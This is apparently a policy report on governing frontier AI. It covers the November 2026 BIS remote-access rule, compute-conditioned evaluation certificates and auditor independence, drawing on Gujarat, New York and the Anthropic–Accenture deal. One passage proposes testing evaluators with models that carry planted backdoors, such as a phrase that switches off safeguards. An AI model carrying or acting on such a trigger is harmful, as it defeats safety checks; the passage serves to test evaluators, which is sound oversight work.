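S. 2938 defines deployment to include open-source releases. It also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced model for use in commerce, but does not define the phrase. A small company that downloaded a covered model and retrained it for medical work might have to join the programme or risk a fine of $1 million a day. Congress could exempt modifications that do not materially increase dangerous capabilities, but the company would still need a way to show that its modifications qualified.

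A strict approval system could also favour companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. They could correct a fault after release, while the developer of an open model would have to convince the reviewer beforehand that no one could easily remove its safeguards. Some open models might never pass. That may be the right result for a model that can help build biological weapons, but it would hurt researchers and small firms that rely on free models.

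A US approval law, like the White House's voluntary reviews, could not stop foreign developers from publishing model weights. Anthropic's framework therefore pairs its rules for developers with measures that work wherever a model comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure. These measures would take years to build, and an approval law could give the country more time to prepare only for models that US developers create first.

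## Conditions on access to computing power

A compute-access condition puts duties on the companies that sell chips or rent out time on them, rather than on the developer, as an approval law does. The usual reason, given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that regulators can detect, measure and withhold computing power more easily than a model's abilities or its training data. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide.

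The US government imposed a new condition on access to computing power in November 2026. It does not concern evaluation, but an evaluation rule could use many of the same mechanisms.

### The remote-access rule

Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Many businesses thought Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres in the region served Chinese customers.

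BIS, the export-control bureau, issued a rule on November 15 to stop this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in listed countries. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The list covers Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as based in a listed country if its ultimate parent is based there. The rule appears to combine the computing power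 provided to all such companies, so two Chinese firms that each rented 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take a data centre over the limit. It also combines separate data centres that work as a single pool.

Suppliers must find out whether the data centre's customers are based in a listed country or controlled by someone who is (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

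The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the data centre itself needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer even though no chip has moved. Suppliers must warn customers of this when they sell the chips. Data centres that were already serving companies in listed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they wish to continue.

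The rule applies based on who the user is and does not require anyone to evaluate a model. It covers a Chinese company even if its model is harmless, while an American company can rent the same chips to train a model that no outsider has examined.

Two parts of the rule do depend on how the chips are used. The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. It also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains a model for a company in a listed one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS therefore already expects suppliers to learn something about their customers' AI work, although ownership is much easier to establish than safety.

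### What 12 million units can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. National Law Review, which made these conversions, notes that the threshold is less than half the amount a customer could have received each year without a licence under an earlier rule.

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, which is common in training, the 12 million TPP of 758 H100s equals 750,000 trillion operations a second. Real training runs reach only part of this peak, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 300,000 trillion (3 × 10^17) operations a second and take about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues,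 2024) assumes 34% utilisation for a large training run, which would raise the time to more than twelve years. Eight-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training, could cut either time by up to half.

BIS has therefore set its limit far below the scale of frontier training. The same chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days, and they could also run a finished model for many users. A low limit makes sense for a rule meant to deny computing power to certain companies. A government that wanted only to ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models could set the limit about 40 times higher, at 500 million TPP. That is roughly 31,600 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in about three months.

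### Earlier attempts, and the closest precedent

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to make access to chips or rented computing power conditional on an evaluation of the customer's model, though several American measures have come close.

The first idea was to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested checking customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, and considered extending the checks to technology companies that use their own chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea in October 2023. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large model. The proposal did not cover American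 developers. A telecommunications advisory committee objected that identifying every customer would do little to prevent cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the proposed reporting requirement.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model, record the internet addresses the customer used, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). The bill did not tie these duties to its audit requirement, so an operator could have rented chips to a developer that had skipped its audit.

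In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. A company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if it met conditions such as keeping at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). None of its main conditions concerned whether anyone had tested a model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce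 the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

The closest precedent was Biden's Executive Order 14141 (Federal Register, 2025), which offered developers federal sites for large AI data centres. Leases were to require the owner or operator to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site. This requirement applied to models that a company trained, ran or stored there, so it would have covered internal use. But the order set no standard for a model to meet, and a developer could avoid the requirement by building on private land. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through the White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, about five months before construction was due to begin.

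Governments attach conditions to chip sales beyond the buyer's identity. A January 2026 BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets suppliers apply to sell certain chips to China if an independent laboratory tests the chips in each shipment and the buyer screens remote users. The laboratory does not test any model. BIS announced that the United Arab Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match its investments with spending on American data centres when the US government approved licence-free chips for Emirati companies. If chip access can depend on a laboratory report or an investment promise, it could also depend on a model evaluation. The difficulty is deciding what the evaluation must cover and who can confirm that it took place.

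### What a cloud provider can check

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as intermediaries between developers and the state. A provider would keep records of large customers, verify what they report, and withhold computing power from those that break the rules. In one of their examples, a provider refuses to supply a large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained any approval it needs.

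Providers already hold much of the necessary information. They bill customers for chips, so they know how many each customer rents and for how long, and can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. Large training runs also have recognisable features, such as thousands of chips working at a steady rate with little internet traffic.

Recognising frontier training runs automatically is less reliable. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy in research conditions, but warn that a 5% error rate could be too high in practice. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were frontier training runs, software with that error rate would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Providers would do better to ask customers what they are running and use the software to decide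 which answers to check.

A provider cannot tell whether an evaluation took place without looking at the customer's code or data. Customers would resist this, especially since some providers develop competing models. Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data secret but issues a verifiable statement about the program it ran, may eventually let a developer prove that it ran a test. But this would not show that the test was good or that an outsider chose it. For the foreseeable future, a provider would have to rely on someone else to certify the evaluation.

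### Designing an evaluation certificate

Suppose Congress barred computing providers from supplying any customer with more than 500 million TPP (total processing performance) for AI work, or with enough computing time for 10^26 operations in total, unless the customer held a valid certificate. The second limit would cover a developer that used fewer chips for longer. For example, 10,000 H100s would stay under the first limit but would complete a run of 10^26 operations in nearly ten months.

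The law would need certificates for three stages:

| Stage | What the provider checks | What the certificate confirms | If there is no valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The customer's identity, owners, stated purpose and order size | A qualified evaluator has reviewed the safety plan and agreed to test the model | The provider supplies chips only up to the limit |
| At checkpoints | The computation used so far | Evaluators have tested a recent saved copy of the model | The provider pauses the run at the next mark |
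| Before large-scale serving | The computing power used to run models | Evaluators have tested the finished version and its safeguards | The provider supplies only enough for testing and repairs |

No model exists before training, so the first certificate could cover only the developer's plans, its security and the results for its previous model. It would still be useful because the developer would have to book an evaluator months before release. That would make it hard for the developer to claim, as the EU's code allows, that it had looked for an evaluator and found none.

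Evaluators could test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, while training continues. On 31,600 H100s, a run would pass 10^25 operations after about nine days and reach its halfway point after about 46. If evaluators took a copy at the first mark and reported before the second, they would have about 37 days, more than the 20 business days that are adequate for most evaluations under the EU's code. Stopping the run for four weeks instead would cost about $42 million in idle time alone, if each chip cost $2 an hour.

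A model may gain abilities later in training, so a good result at a checkpoint should permit only further training. The certificate for serving the model would require the fullest evaluation and apply to one version. It should cover large-scale use by the developer's own staff as well as by the public, because both run on a provider's chips in the same way. This is one of the better arguments for placing conditions on compute, since internal use is hard to define in most release rules, but a provider can measure the computing power involved without knowing who the users are.

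A provider could confirm that a developer held a certificate for version 5 of its model, but could not easily tell whether the developer was serving version 6 instead. Confidential computing might solve this by letting chips report a digital fingerprint of the model they run. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that such methods were still unproven in ordinary commercial use. Until they are proven, inspectors would have to make occasional checks at the developer.

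### Who issues the certificate, and what happens when it expires

The provider should not judge the evaluation, because it could have a financial reason to approve a partner's model or obstruct a competitor's. Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have close ties to Anthropic. The provider should only need to look up the certificate on a public register that shows the developer, the stage, the evaluator and the expiry date. The evaluation report would go to a regulator.

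CAISI or government-licensed private evaluators, like the independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act, could issue certificates. An Illinois audit would not be enough, because it does not have to include testing the model. A compute-access condition therefore depends on the same supply of qualified evaluators as an approval law.

Congress would also have to decide whether a certificate meant that a model had passed an evaluation or only undergone one. Requiring a pass would in effect make the certificate a model licence enforced by the cloud provider. If Congress required only an evaluation, a developer could still get its chips after an alarming report. A sensible compromise would be to issue certificates for completed evaluations but let the regulator suspend one after a finding of severe risk, subject to quick review by a court.

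The effects of expiry should depend on whether a model is in training or in use. A provider can pause a training run with little harm to anyone but the developer, which can restart from its last saved copy. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks use every day could do serious damage. In that case, the provider might freeze the developer's computing capacity at its current level for 30 days and then reduce it in steps, unless a regulator orders an immediate stop. A developer that has applied for renewal on time should not lose access to chips because the evaluator is late. It should also keep enough computing power for evaluators to finish their tests and its own staff to fix any faults.

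### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta run much of their AI work on their own chips, so they can train models without an outside provider. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal supply of computing power like a sale to a customer, which would bring it under the same rules. But the company would then be checking its own certificate. The researchers accept that such companies have unusually strong incentives to report falsely, and suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and licences for the providers.

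A government could instead make external evaluation a condition of buying chips. Nvidia, for example, might have to see a valid certificate before it delivered another 50,000 processors to a frontier developer's data centre. The largest companies buy chips continually, so this would give them a reason to cooperate. But it would not affect chips already installed, and a company with enough of them could finish its next model before it needed more.

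Google also designs its own AI chips, so a condition on Nvidia's sales would miss many of its processors. A government could cover them with a rule like the November one, which also restricts the foundries that manufacture advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved. The new rule could require a foundry to ask for an evaluation certificate. But a dispute about one model could then hold up chips for every other product that used them.

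For companies with their own data centres, it would be simpler for the law to require model evaluations directly and penalise refusal. Compute records would then serve as evidence. An inspector who knew that a company had run 30,000 chips for three months could ask to see the resulting model.

### Split and foreign training runs

A developer could divide its work among four providers, each supplying 8,000 H100s, or about 127 million TPP, which is well below the limit in the example. BIS's rule on linked data centres would cover this if the four sites worked together as one system. It might not if the developer trained for a month with one provider and then moved the saved model to the next. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting up bank deposits to avoid automatic reports.

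Providers would therefore have to report large customers to a central register that added up each customer's use across providers. They should report each customer's rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal part of a large run before any provider sees the whole. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). But reporting would be voluntary, and the bill targets customers in China and other rival countries, so it could miss a domestic developer that split its runs to avoid evaluation without arousing suspicion.

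Developers could also train abroad. The November rule shows that the United States has some power to regulate them there, because it applies to advanced American chips in foreign data centres, regardless of who owns the data centres. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. A similar rule with an evaluation requirement would therefore not cover an American developer training at home. It would also not cover foreign data centres whose chips were made without American technology, and a strict condition would encourage more countries to make such chips. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute oversight needs international agreement to keep developers from moving to places with weaker rules.

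### Cheaper algorithms

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The 758 H100s at BIS's limit could then train it in about 16 months instead of more than ten years, and a provider watching for runs of 10^26 operations would not notice the run.

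Lowering the threshold each year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would cover more customers whose work is harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other signs of risk, such as the type of training data or the scale of use. Executive Order 14110 did this by setting a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a cloud provider normally cannot see what data a customer is using, so it would again have to rely on what the customer says.

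The threshold could still work as a first filter. The most capable models may continue to use the most computing power even if last year's abilities come to need much less, and new dangers are likely to appear in those models first. By the time a smaller company can reproduce the same abilities, evaluators will at least know what to look for. But conditions on computing power alone would not make the smaller company submit to an evaluation.

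### Computing power spent after training

The 10^26 threshold does not count the computing power used to run a finished model, even if a developer runs thousands of copies at once. Someone could also retrain an open-weight model for hacking with a small fraction of the original computation. A 39-day run on 758 H100s could add 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies ways of governing AI at the time of use by how feasible they are.

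A condition on providers has an advantage here over a law that counts only training operations, because a provider can measure the chips a customer uses for any purpose. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale serving as well as training. The third certificate in the example would therefore apply to a heavily used model even if its training had stayed below the limit, such as an untested model that a developer ran on 40,000 chips. It would not apply to a criminal group that needed only 50 chips to attack a hospital, and lowering the limit far enough to reach such a group would cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

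### BIS's disputed authority over computing services

BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which also cast doubt on the June export order against Anthropic. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to the remote use of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the act and that BIS has now restricted remote access without it.

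BIS can reply that the new rule controls the chips, which are plainly subject to export law, and merely takes account of how their owner will use them. This argument is convincing when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre abroad. It is weaker when BIS calls a change of customers a "transfer", because the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

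Even more contestably, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says that its 2023 rule always required a licence if a company from a listed country was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had understood the 2023 rule to cover only chips sent to such companies. If a court rejects BIS's reading, the new limits on remote access could also become vulnerable to challenge.

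For requiring evaluations, this dispute matters mostly outside the United States. BIS reviews licence applications under the November rule case by case, and could perhaps let a foreign data centre serve a Chinese developer only if CAISI had tested the developer's model. It could not use export law to impose the same condition on an American company training a model in Texas. Heim and colleagues found that the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal cover only foreign customers, and that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information but does not support continuing oversight. A condition on domestic computing power would need a new law.

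### Chip location checks

Congress may soon settle part of the argument about remote access to advanced chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act in the yearly defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. As Eastland describes them, neither act would require anyone to evaluate a model.

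On November 30 Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show where Nvidia's processors are. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises policies that assume such tools work without demonstrating it, and Nvidia's announcement does not show how well the software resists determined attempts to defeat it.

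A certificate system works only if regulators know which data centres can train frontier models. Reliable chip tracking would help by making it harder to assemble 30,000 chips at an undeclared site. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips sent abroad, so Congress would have to add a register of large domestic clusters. Executive Order 14110 had begun one by requiring companies to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters. Even a complete register would show only where the chips were, so regulators would still need a certificate from a qualified evaluator to know whether anyone had tested the models running on them.

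## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: evidence from other audit duties

A regulator can learn little from a certificate if the evaluator who signed it wanted to please the developer. Under the Illinois Act, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's code of practice, developers choose their own evaluators, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that outside assessments could involve fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviews. An experiment with factories in western India suggests that this benefit depends heavily on who hires the evaluator.

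### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants hired and paid the auditors, although the state regulated who could do the work. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

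The researchers worked with the regulator to put 233 of the study's 473 plants, picked at random, under new audit rules, and left the other 240 under the old ones. For two years they assigned auditors to the first group by lot and paid them from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year, but depended on accuracy in the second. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings then earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

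Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules the figure was about 5%, roughly 80% lower.

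In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These same firms reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

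Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. In Illinois, a critical audit carries no penalty of its own, so better auditors might produce more honest reports without making developers any more careful.

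The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not test it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats some of the readings. A legislature that copied only the common pool could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

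### What carries over to AI

An evaluator paid by a developer has the same conflict of interest, because it also hopes to be rehired. The remedy is harder to copy, mainly because of the repeat checks. A particulate reading is a single number with a fixed legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that for frontier models there is little agreement even on what the key risks are.

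Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, a second team can run the same automated test on the same system, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Searching for unknown weaknesses is harder to repeat because it depends on skill and luck. Suppose a good team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw in a week. If two equally good teams each spend a week looking, there is a 24% chance that the first misses the flaw and the second finds it. One missed flaw is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator was lenient. Gujarat's auditors took several readings at each of many plants, so a pattern soon appeared. A frontier evaluator might complete only three evaluations a year, so a pattern would take longer to appear.

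A regulator could get around this by planting flaws itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to test monitors by secretly changing the thing they monitor and seeing whether they report it. Adding pollution to a river for such a test wouldn't be sensible, but a regulator could give evaluators a model with hidden weaknesses, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and count how many they find. This would test competence well but honesty less well, since evaluators might guess that the model came from the regulator and try harder than usual.

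Random assignment would also have fewer evaluators to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only two or three evaluators might be qualified for a biological-weapons evaluation. Even so, assignment would stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator after a bad report. Since it takes months to learn how a developer works, a three-year assignment would make more sense than a new draw every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits such as company accounts.

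### New York City's hiring algorithms

An audit duty can also fail because few companies acknowledge that it applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75.

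The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very poor result and keep using the tool. It sets no professional qualifications for auditors. Most importantly, it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. An employer that treats a tool's score as one factor among several, and gives it no more weight than the others, can conclude without anyone's approval that it needs no audit.

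For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18, which is under 5%, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders could not tell these employers apart from the ones that ignored the law, which is what the title refers to.

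In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier developers would find it harder to go unnoticed in this way, because there are few of them and their largest models are well known. But the public cannot see how much computation a developer used, so a company close to 10^26 operations could decide privately that a law does not apply to it. Requiring developers just below the threshold to file a short statement of their training compute would let a regulator check. A published list of the companies the regulator considers covered would also help, by making a missing audit easier to notice.

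### Company accounts and online platforms

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the law tries to control this conflict of interest by having inspectors check the auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud that its auditor had missed or tolerated. Duflo and colleagues note that the board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Its inspectors also review finished audits, and in 2023 they found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They pick some audits because they seem risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these failures occurred in a profession that has had detailed standards for decades, while AI evaluators have hardly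 any. Lawmakers who let developers keep choosing their evaluators should expect to need inspectors permanently.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to be audited yearly, is useful mainly for its precise independence rules. An auditor must not have provided the platform with other services related to the matters it audits in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor can check whether it meets these rules from its own schedule and invoices, which is harder to do with the Illinois Act because it leaves "financial interest" undefined.

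| Audit duty | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, by lot | A common pool | Independent engineering colleges |
| New York hiring tools | The employer or the tool's seller | The employer or the tool's seller | No dedicated body |
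| US company accounts | A committee of the company's board | The company | The oversight board |
| Large platforms in the EU | The platform | The platform | No dedicated body |
| Illinois frontier audits | The developer | Usually the developer | No dedicated body |

Only the Gujarat experiment took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the audited company. In 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, but there is still little evidence of how such a system performs over decades. The researchers warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

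### Who could evaluate frontier models

The field's few hundred specialists are spread thinly across very different subjects. Among private groups, SecureBio is known for biological risks, Irregular for hacking, Apollo Research for deception by models, and METR for models' ability to work on their own. The British and American government institutes cover several of these areas. Large consultancies have begun to enter the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

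A few hundred specialists would be too few under a mandate. If five developers each needed a team of ten for each of the EU code's four kinds of risk, they would occupy 200 specialists. Measures to protect trade secrets could make the shortage worse. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, developers and evaluators have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A team that could have served three developers in a year might then serve only one.

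Much of the evaluators' expertise comes from the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI, and it is hard to see where else the first evaluators could have learned how frontier models are built. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sacks often opposes AI regulation, but the complaint shows why a statute should say which ties count as conflicts of interest, since otherwise anyone who dislikes a finding can attack the evaluator's personal connections.

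### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Staff led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models develop during training and question the people who build them. They will test models and safeguards and assess whether models act as their developers intend. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than 13 times CAISI's budget.

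Anthropic's partnership with Accenture could greatly increase the supply of evaluators. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic will bring in other evaluators.

It does much less for independence. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly, and the two were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, in March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude, and it expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own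 independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

A limit on fees alone would not cover this conflict. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, while a specialist group with 30 staff could easily exceed a 10% limit with one contract. But the small group might lose only that contract by reporting a dangerous flaw in Claude, while Accenture would be warning its own clients about a product it helps them install. The Digital Services Act's specific ban might not cover the conflict either, because it concerns services the auditor sells to the platform, and much of Accenture's business involving Claude consists of buying it or selling work based on it to others. The Act's general rule against conflicts of interest might still apply.

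More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a stricter test in a letter published on the day of the announcement. The letter said that embedded evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them, should have no other significant business with them, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture fails the condition on other business.

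Anthropic concedes that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", but says it is paying Accenture itself because the work is urgent, The Straits Times reports. It is also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. Paying an imperfect evaluator is defensible while no pool exists, but the lack of a pool does not explain why Anthropic didn't pick a firm with fewer commercial ties.

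Control over publication is another weakness. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. As recently as October 5, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with independence, because a developer that must approve a report can block a conclusion it dislikes, and the public may never learn of it.

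### What a statute would have to specify

A public body should select the evaluator. It could keep a list of qualified organisations for each kind of risk and pick one at random, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. The developer could object for stated reasons, as it can when the European Commission appoints experts, but could not choose a replacement. This change would matter most, and the large developers would probably oppose it more than any other.

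The money should come from a levy on all covered developers, in proportion to their revenue. If the country needed 25 evaluations a year at $5 million each, and five had to be repeated, the levy would have to raise $150 million. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay $60 million, which is 0.3% of its revenue if it took in $20 billion. It could not reduce that bill by finding a more lenient evaluator. However, evaluators would then depend on whoever controls the pool. Congress could limit this by fixing the budget for several years at a time, so that an official could not cut the funding of an evaluator that had embarrassed a favoured company.

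Evaluators need expertise in the specific risk they assess, as in the EU code. Illinois asks for more general experience, which would let a team of excellent hackers assess whether a model helps people grow viruses. A law could approve evaluators separately for biology, hacking and loss of control, with a practical examination on models containing planted flaws. Groups strong in only one area could still form joint teams.

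Some evaluators would also need security clearance, since tests of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may draw on classified knowledge. In the United States, clearance usually requires citizenship and takes months, and many of the best AI researchers are foreign. The law should require clearance only where a test uses classified material, because requiring it of every evaluator might leave very few to choose from.

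Rules on funding should cover business in both directions between developers and evaluators, including shares, joint products and large purchases as well as fees. An evaluator should publish all its financial ties to developers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want waiting periods for staff who move between developers and evaluators. US law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. A similar one-year rule for AI would do the field little harm, while a five-year ban could cut off its main source of expertise. Shares are a harder problem because a former employee may have most of their wealth in a developer's stock. They should have to sell it or stay away from that developer's models and those of its close competitors.

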